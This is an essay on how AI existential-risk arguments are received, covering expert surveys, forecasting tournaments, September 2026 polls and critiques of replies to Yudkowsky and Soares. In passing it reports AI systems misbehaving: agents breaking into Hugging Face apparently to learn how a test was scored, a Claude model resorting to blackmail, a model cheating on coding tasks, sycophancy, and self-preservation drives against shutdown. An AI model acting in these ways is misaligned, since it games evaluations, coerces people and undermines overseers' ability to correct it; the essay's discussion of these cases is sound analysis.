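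Kestin and Soares took their main question from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, in which the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. But the Harvard audience was also told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose someone thinks AI has a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster if nobody intervenes, and that there is a 50 per cent chance governments will intervene and remove the danger. That person's p(doom) is 20 per cent, but the correct answer to the Harvard question would be 40. The list of answer ranges may also have raised the estimates, because five of the seven started at 20 per cent or higher, which could make such figures seem normal to a newcomer.

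Social pressure could also explain the shift. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker know which answer he hopes for, and this speaker was one of the two people running the poll. Anonymous voting by phone reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Forty people answered only the first poll. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

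Kestin and Soares discuss most of these limits, but they don't mention that the study had no control group. Some people change their answer simply because they have had an hour to think, or because somebody asked them twice. Researchers usually account for this by giving a randomly chosen half of the audience a talk on something else and measuring how much their answers change.

Newcomers may have changed their minds because they learned something the experts already knew, or because they hadn't yet heard the best replies. In the second case, a good speaker on the other side would have moved them just as far in the other direction. Giving a similar audience an hour with Pinker would help distinguish these explanations. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their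 beliefs, but it could equally mean that newcomers became more confident than they should have after an hour.

### Experts who hadn't met the argument

Politicians cite AI researchers more often than anyone else on whether AI could end humanity, but many of these researchers know little about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Field asked how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

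Beliefs fell into two clusters. People who see AI as a *controllable tool* tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group also wanted AI to surpass humans sooner than the second group did.

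The clusters match Pinker's and Schmidt's replies surprisingly well. Thirty-five per cent of these experts agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

The usual answer to that claim is instrumental convergence, but only 21 per cent of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" it, which is lower than the share in his own figures. A third of the experts knew no more than the name of the alignment problem.

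Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, and some of his figures fit this. Among people who knew about *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 25 people knew about scalable oversight, so 15 per cent is about four of them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the idea accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

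At least two other things could explain such a weak link. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers also learn the vocabulary for their work, so a handful of them could produce much of the correlation. And people can have the idea without knowing the term, since 51 per cent of the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned participants one of four texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and the dramatic scenario raised it no more than the magazine article did. Field thinks people may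 be defensive about their worldviews, but the experiment was probably too small to tell. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and with groups that small, only a large change in opinion would have been clearly detectable.

His most quoted result is that 77 per cent (78 in the abstract) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43 per cent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. These views are consistent, since someone can think that aircraft engineers should worry about crashes and that passengers worry too much. The 77 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many experts accept the extinction argument.

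"Specialist" is a poor category for deciding whom to believe, because different groups of specialists disagree. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A journalist could truthfully use the label "AI experts" for a panel drawn equally from safety research and industry, which would average about 2.6 and appear worried, or for one drawn equally from universities and industry, which would average 3.4 and appear relaxed.

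The first of those three averages is also the least reliable, because Field surveyed at most about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. They knew less than the others about some standard tools of machine learning, so each camp can say the other lacks relevant knowledge. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

People who train models may therefore be less prepared to judge premise 3 than premises 1 and 2. Their work teaches them a lot about how current systems behave, but the argument that a more capable system would resist correction is separate, and most of these experts hadn't studied it.

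### Forecasters who argued for months

An hour's talk or a five-minute text may be too short to change minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, ran a four-month tournament with 169 people. They included specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics over short periods. Participants debated online in teams, and the organisers paid cash prizes for the comments that teammates found most useful.

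In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, reports estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In private, before any discussion, the median superforecaster estimated 0.5 per cent and the median AI expert 6 per cent. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38 and 3 per cent.

Whether the two groups converged depends on how the gap is measured. In percentage points it shrank by more than half, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. All the narrowing came from experts becoming less worried, since the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. Karger isn't sure that argument caused the experts' change and calls the persuasion "largely a wash".

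In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by the funder's staff and others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and met on video calls, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

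An outsider who trusted both groups equally would start from about 12.5 per cent if they averaged the two estimates, or 1.6 per cent if they took the geometric mean. Hardly any participants seem to have trusted the other group enough to do either.

The organisers considered several explanations:

- *The two sides misunderstood each other.* Probably not, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.
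- *They expected different things in the next few years.* This explained very little. One of the best questions they found that events would settle by 2030 should close only about 5 per cent of the gap.
- *They expected different things later on.* This explained more. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.
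- *They started from different pictures of the world.* The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

The two sides nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing, and premise 2 was where they disagreed.

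*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation of the 2022 result. If people had weighed the evidence carefully, they should have influenced each other more. The result makes more sense if people look for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when the outcome can't embarrass them later. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

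A reader of the institute's summary drew the harsher conclusion that if a complicated argument can't persuade smart people whom the organisers chose for their record of good predictions, it isn't good enough to overcome the general rule that complicated arguments about the future are wrong. This is a strong point, but its weight depends on whether skill at predicting other things carries over to AI.

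### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given that outcome an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four such tests of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

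So the superforecasters' record didn't carry over well to AI progress, which weakens the reader's point. But this doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because a correct forecast about a mathematics contest in 2025 is at best weak evidence that a forecaster is right about human survival to 2100. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and predicting no change did at least as well as the typical individual. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The more accurate forecasters didn't tend toward any particular view about the risk of extinction.

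The sceptics of 2023 were unimpressed by theory but said a demonstration would change their minds. One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did neither, as far as METR reported, but they came closer to a demonstration than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

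The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, how important AI will be by 2040. The panel answered on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but barely moved among members of the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Nobody had arranged a debate between the two surveys, so the superforecasters were probably reacting to nine months of new AI models.

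People can expect AI to matter more without fearing it more. About 70 per cent of those superforecasters thought AI would be good for America over the next 20 years, compared with 58 per cent of experts and 42 per cent of the public.

A few weeks later the panel estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert said 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The same people can thus give a reassuring figure or an alarming one, depending on how fast they think AI is progressing. The panel answered before the July break-in and before Coxon resigned.

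### Two per cent or one in 30 million

All these studies rely on people meaning something definite by a percentage, and the 2022 tournament gave a reason to doubt that they do. Karger and his colleagues also questioned several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2 per cent, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When the researchers asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million.

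That is a 600,000-fold drop, and nobody had said anything about AI. The shift at Harvard looks tiny by comparison. It is hard to tell which answer is closer to what people believe. Someone who says 2 per cent may only mean "unlikely", but seeing the list also influences people's answers, as the Harvard ranges may have done. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest figure that remained.

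Prominent people have the same trouble. Karger recalls a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero risk, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." That is more than twice the initial estimate from the AI experts in the tournament.

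A non-specialist's p(doom) should therefore count for less than the reasons given for it. Comparisons are more reliable when the question's wording stays the same and participants are randomly assigned what to read. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which met both conditions, five alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by about 7 per cent of the scale. At Harvard, the mean response rose by 6 per cent of its scale after an hour with Soares. The two questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but it would be unwise to assume that a long, careful case moves people much further than headlines do.

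Neither result shows which argument works. The headlines differed from the other texts in topic, and the Harvard audience heard the whole case at once. To find out whether people respond to the evolution analogy, the point about testing or the Hugging Face break-in, researchers would have to present each argument to a different random group, keep the length and speaker the same, and ask again a month later. Field's experiment was a start, but his four texts differed in author, age, style and subject, so even if one had clearly worked best, it would have been hard to explain why.

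### The polls of September 2026

Within about three weeks of Coxon's resignation, at least four polling organisations had asked Americans about AI.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results of a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen per cent said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. These groups add up to the 63 per cent behind the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). However, "moderate", the most common of the three answers, could mean a chance of one in three or one in a thousand.

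In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents said they were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about this threat. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, most respondents feared that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and even more feared what people would do with it.

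Most of these questions have no earlier answers to compare with, so it is hard to tell whether Coxon influenced the figures. One exception is a question Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March, whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who said yes rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the poll that ended on 20 September. That poll sampled 1,277 people and, assuming a similar number in August, a difference of up to about four points could be chance. In July 2023, well before Coxon became known, 70 per cent of American voters in a YouGov poll already agreed with the "global priority" statement. The events of September may have affected public discussion of AI more than opinions about it.

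People's answers about AI risk are also hard to reconcile. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June, the public gave only a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people, or doing $100 billion of damage, by 2050. Experts said 62 per cent and superforecasters 70. Three months later, 37 per cent of Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or would almost certainly do so. The two surveys had different respondents, and a good deal had happened between them. Still, the mismatch suggests that many respondents were expressing unease about AI rather than reporting a forecast.

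### Agreeing, ranking and acting

It is easy to agree with a pollster that something is dangerous, but support for a remedy falls as the remedy gets more demanding. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Politico's pollsters found 48 per cent for a pause and 31 per cent against. According to CBS News, very few want to stop AI completely.

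In Politico's poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, and 48 per cent backed a pause. So at least 15 per cent saw that risk but didn't back a pause. Some of them presumably accept the race argument. Others may think a pause would fail, or may not have thought about it at all.

Public opinion on the AI race depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. CBS News didn't force that choice, and most people said America must develop AI faster than China. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could each accurately cite one of these polls. Neither poll asked about an agreement that binds both the United States and China.

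That statement also doesn't require respondents to choose, since it places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A voter can agree that AI is a global priority and then vote entirely on rents and petrol prices. To measure priority, a pollster would have to ask people to rank AI against other issues, or to say what they would give up for a safer technology. Measuring action would require counting letters to Congress, donations or votes. Three years after 70 per cent of voters endorsed the statement, Reuters noted that calls for federal action had produced little.

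People may prioritise a danger even if they think it unlikely. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the main threats to humanity. The superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction by AI at well under 1 per cent, gave AI the largest share, and so did the experts. Karger wonders whether the two groups would also agree on laws, such as making AI companies liable for the harm they do, even while their estimates of the risk differ tenfold.

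## How safety researchers judge these replies

Months of argument hardly moved the forecasters on either side, so whether a reply persuades people is a poor guide to whether it is any good. Safety researchers, and the safety writers who do much of the arguing in public, judge replies in other ways. They have no official list of standards, but four questions keep coming up in what they write:

- Does the reply address a premise that the other side has stated?
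- Does it meet the strongest version of that premise?
- Would it have predicted what later happened?
- Would its author accept the same reasoning about another danger?

A reply can fail on all four and still reach a true conclusion. The argument that AI must be safe because computers are only sand is worthless, but AI might still be safe.

### What the questions catch

In the week Coxon resigned, a columnist assured readers in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". The joke doesn't address any of the argument's premises, because Coxon and Hubinger were worried about systems that don't exist yet. The columnist makes a better point later, complaining that people in the industry don't believe humans could collectively decide to forbid such a technology. This responds to the claim that the technology is inevitable, and MIRI would agree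 with it.

Professional reviewers make this kind of mistake too. The New York Times's reviewer complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book never defines "superintelligence" or "intelligence". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that the definitions are on pages 4 and 20. (Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected this exchange and many others in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*.)

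In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Mowshowitz describes people who argue that no machine could be all-knowing or all-powerful, and conclude that superintelligence would be a fairly normal technology. But a machine could be far more capable than the best human without being all-powerful. One of his examples is the claim that AI can't turn lead into gold, however good it gets. Physicists had already turned lead into gold in 2025, at enormous expense.

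But people who defend a claim also choose which version to present. Mowshowitz has mostly stopped mentioning self-replicating nanomachines, although he thinks them rather likely, because critics attack that claim and then dismiss everything else. He prefers to argue without assuming the AI has exotic technology. That is sensible, since the case doesn't need nanomachines. Still, a critic who attacks nanomachines isn't attacking a straw man, because Yudkowsky and Soares include molecular machines in their own takeover story.

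The question about prediction works best when people commit themselves in advance. Mowshowitz asks those who expect AI to stop short of superintelligence to write down the least impressive thing they think it will never be able to do. He also says that a long period of clearly diminishing returns would move him towards their view.

Critics can also use the question about other dangers. In "If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?", his reply to the book, the economist Robin Hanson argued that its reasoning proves far too much, because by the same logic almost any large change in our descendants would be a catastrophe. Mowshowitz answered that Hanson had attacked a claim the book doesn't make, that training gives *no* information about what a mind will later want. Hanson himself summarized the book as claiming that it gives "little".

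### Five catalogues of objections

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, devoted a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019) to the objections he had met. The chapter is now dated, since it appeared three years before ChatGPT, when many of his opponents were AI researchers who thought superintelligence impossible or too distant to matter. Russell sorts objections by what the speaker is doing, such as denying the problem, changing the subject or proposing an easy fix that begins "can't we just". One of the denials is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. To people who said it was too soon to worry, he replied that nobody would say so about a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years.

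He would welcome a decisive objection, and he thinks people could build safe machines by making them uncertain about what humans want, so that the machines accept correction. He also borrows a joke from Scott Alexander, in which sceptics and believers agree that a few bright people should study the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and differ only in which point they make first. The joke is now out of date, because MIRI and Senator Sanders want a ban.

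Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) is a survey, but he treats disagreement partly as a problem to be explained and corrected. He compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for their causes and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. This approach suits a settled question, such as whether smoking causes cancer. Nobody has comparable data on extinction by AI, so in drawing the comparison he takes for granted much of what the sceptics dispute.

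Yoshua Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024. He responds in turn to people who believe that human-level AI is centuries away, that it will be kind to us, that America must beat China, or that treaties won't work. The error he finds most often is unjustified confidence. He doesn't claim to know that disaster is coming. He had begun to speak publicly about the danger only the year before, and had held some of his opponents' positions himself. The essay predates the break-ins of 2026, so it doesn't address them.

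Yudkowsky and Soares put further answers online when their book came out in 2025. They are most concerned that people mistakenly infer helpful aims from an AI's helpful behaviour. They write that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness", conceding with "mostly" that today's systems usually do help.

Liron Shapira's "Doom Train" is the least scholarly of the five and perhaps the most useful in conversation. Each stop on the train is a claim that would make doom unlikely if it were true, and he asks guests on his podcast where they get off, as in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*. Shapira considers it an error to reject the conclusion without being able to name a stop, though getting off isn't an error in itself.

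One version of the train has eleven stops, each an objection to the argument for doom. If someone gives each objection only a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them is right is 0.9¹¹, or 31 per cent. So someone who finds every objection implausible can still think doom less likely than not.

The train is better at locating disagreements than at resolving them. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a mathematics student named Liam Robins went through the stops and raised his estimate of P(doom) from 3 to 8 per cent, which Shapira called one of the biggest changes he had ever seen. Another Shapira episode, *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, has a segment on why his guests never change their minds and on the one guest who did.

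### Different expectations or bad faith

Judges also disagree about why people give bad replies. Mowshowitz's theory is that sincere disputes about AI are usually disputes about what future AI will be able to do. He describes three "pills" that a person may or may not have swallowed:

- *The AI pill:* AI can do what it already does.
- *The AGI pill:* it will soon do a lot more. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people.)
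- *The ASI pill:* within our lifetimes it will do nearly everything better than people. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

He thinks most people haven't even taken the AI pill, because they tried a chatbot years ago and remember its failures. He considers refusing the AGI pill unreasonable. He thinks taking it and going no further is mistaken but reasonable, as long as the person faces up to what it implies.

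This theory explains a lot, since someone who expects AI to end up about as capable as a good office worker has no reason to give anything up to prevent a takeover. The 2023 forecasters fit it only partly, because both sides expected AI to outperform people by 2100 and still disagreed enormously about the risk.

He adds other causes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. People also disagree about how dangerous a given level of ability would be, what governments could do about it, and how to weigh conflicting values. People with different expectations can still want the same thing. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence", but he signed the July petition alongside people who fear extinction. Mowshowitz puts Ball's optimism down to his not having taken the ASI pill, but says the AGI pill is enough to justify nearly every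 measure under serious discussion in August 2026, such as safety testing, audits and liability.

The theory covers only sincere disputes, and Mowshowitz thinks many are insincere. In October he described personal attacks as the main strategy against the growing support for AI safety (*AI #189*). He thinks Sam Altman's assurances that life won't change much after superintelligence are nonsense meant to soothe an audience. He may be right in both cases. But if he can call a dispute insincere whenever it isn't about capabilities, no dispute could count against his theory.

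Other judges are ruder. A commentator known as Janus, who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong, guesses that people who call him *obviously* wrong are "not very smart". Mowshowitz thinks they are choosing not to think well or aren't trying to say what is true. Like the sales-pitch theory, these accusations fail to address the argument itself.

### Whether Pinker owed his critics a debate

Alexander and Pinker at first argued as much about manners as about AI. Alexander offered to debate "anywhere, anytime", and Shapira listed the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. If the accusation is accurate, those remarks fail on the first question because none of them addresses a premise.

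Pinker denied having called Alexander names and apologised for any unintended offence. He called competitive debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He said he had taken part in only one, and it wasn't edifying. He also thought it odd to bet on an audience vote rather than on a checkable prediction.

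Alexander agreed that debates are bad at finding the truth, but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's writing on AI was "dishonorable", and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

The two men agreed about debates but disagreed about what Pinker had done to deserve one. Pinker has since replied at length in writing, as scholars normally do, which gives readers more to check than a live debate would. He was also right that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person, but calling a scenario "preposterous" doesn't show which step in it is false. Alexander faulted Pinker for a lack of respect, so it was strange that he hoped to watch him "squirm".

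Pinker headed the opening section of his November reply "Really? Really?" and turned the question about prediction on Alexander. He pointed out that 2027, the year in the title of the scenario Alexander had co-written, was about six weeks away, and that its authors had called it the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. But 2027 is when the scenario's AI overtakes its makers. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030.

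Humanity's survival through any one year is very weak evidence about a forecast like Alexander's. A 20 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.3 per cent a year, so if humanity survives to the end of 2027, the estimate should fall to about 19.8 per cent. The fair way to judge both men is by what they expected AI to be able to do by a given date, and on that measure Alexander has done better so far.

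A demand for public debate is more reasonable when the other party is building the technology. The head of an AI company may harm everyone else if he is wrong, whereas Pinker would only have given some bad advice, so it seems fair to ask the company head to answer his most serious critics in person. Even then, a debate has limited value because he could lose it and go back to work, and an outside audit would constrain him more.

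### Turning the questions on the judges

Clara Collier worries about superintelligence, but her *More Was Possible* (2025) is one of the harshest reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She complains that the book's introduction gives only two sentences to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it. She thinks the argument needs that jump, because if progress is gradual, people will get more than one try at aligning powerful systems, and studying today's models will help. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

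She also says the authors use evidence selectively. They argue that AIs will have strange aims because companies grow them by training instead of writing them line by line. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write them by hand. Suppose someone thinks the two kinds of AI are equally likely, and puts the danger at 80 per cent for trained AI and 40 per cent for handwritten AI. That person's overall estimate is 60 per cent, and learning that AI is trained should raise it to 80. Someone who would have said 80 per cent for either kind has no reason to change their estimate. Yudkowsky explained this rule himself in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

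He could answer that he has two arguments, one for each kind of machine, and that both are sound. In that case, readers should know that modern training methods aren't what first convinced him.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related criticism. It lists six kinds of evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer for alien drives, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic. People also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so these cases are weak evidence that AI's aims are alien. They are better evidence that its aims are unwanted, which is all premise 3 requires, so the case for stopping can survive this criticism even if the book is wrong about machine psychology.

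In her own review a year ago, Collier wrote that when AIs had acted against people's interests, their motives hadn't been very strange. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test was scored, fit that description well. She also reported that even "AI 2027" predicted humans would get plenty of chances to catch a misbehaving AI. OpenAI got such a chance in June and let the run continue.

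Most safety researchers, by her account, think alignment is hard but worth attempting. They can accept much of what the book says about a superintelligence built tomorrow and still reject its title, because getting from one to the other takes an extra step:

1. If somebody built superintelligence with today's methods in today's world, everyone would die.
2. By the time anybody does build it, researchers may have spent years with more capable AI, seen it misbehave more often and found better methods.
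3. None of that will make enough difference.
4. So if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

A researcher can doubt step 3 and still think the risk is high. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40 per cent, though he says the figure is very approximate and changes from day to day. He signed the July petition because he thinks more time would help. He would use it for better tools for seeing inside models, independent audits and automating alignment research, among other things.

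The judges also criticize one another. Alexander has written against what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies, their employees and countries should stop building advanced AI whatever anyone else does. He supports a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen, and he fears that if the people most worried about alignment all stop, the race will go on without them. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He finds many of Alexander's arguments "quite poor by the standards that Scott Alexander would apply to himself", but says the practical difference between them is smaller than it looks.

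A catalogue of other people's errors can protect its author from criticism, because the author may be tempted to treat a new objection as one already listed and answer that one instead. Mowshowitz uses the label "intelligence denialism" for the idea that being smarter stops helping at some point. Two readers of his post raised objections that deserve their own answers. One, which the label fits badly, was that intelligence may be like roundness, where a thing can always get rounder but each improvement matters less than the last. The other was that AI will become superhuman only in fields like mathematics and programming, where it can generate its own training data, and will improve slowly elsewhere.

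Refuting fifty bad objections doesn't make the warning more likely to be true either, since people would raise bad objections whether or not it was true. The catalogues also mostly list one side's mistakes. Katja Grace, who is worried about AI herself, described a mistake on the other side in her 2022 essay on slowing down AI. She suspected that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited, and so consider a pause worthless if it can't last forever.

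### One statement and two fair judges

Mowshowitz reprints the September 2025 statement in which Matthew Yglesias recommended the book. The statement is short enough to test against all four questions, and any judge should pass it on the first. Yglesias doubts premise 2, that superintelligence is imminent. He also says that the people running AI companies gave in to rivalry and commercial pressure, but he doesn't use this as evidence about what the machines would do.

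Two fair judges could disagree about Yglesias's reply to the strongest version of the argument. He writes that he doesn't find "0% odds of survival" credible. According to comments that Mowshowitz passes on, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the odds at something like 0.5 to 2 per cent. A strict judge would say that Yglesias rejected a claim nobody had made. A lenient one would answer that the book's title suggests zero odds, and that Yglesias's recommendations would be the same either way.

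They could disagree even more about prediction. Yglesias called it "fundamentally non-credible" that the companies were 12 to 24 months from a safe superintelligence that would massively outperform people in every field. The 12 months ran out in September 2026 without one, so a lenient judge would say his doubt looks justified so far. A strict judge would point out that the 24 months run until September 2027, and that an internal OpenAI model has meanwhile solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They would need to know what Yglesias had expected AI to be able to do by now to settle the disagreement, and he didn't say.

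The question about other dangers can be illustrated with an engineered virus. If a biologist said that releasing it would be profoundly dangerous but that no laboratory would be able to make it for years, most people would want to start inspecting laboratories now. Yglesias seems to accept that reasoning, since he calls the risks "much too close for comfort", but he finds the book's remedies unpersuasive and offers none of his own. The strict judge would mark him down for that, while the lenient one would reply that a book recommendation doesn't have to propose policy.
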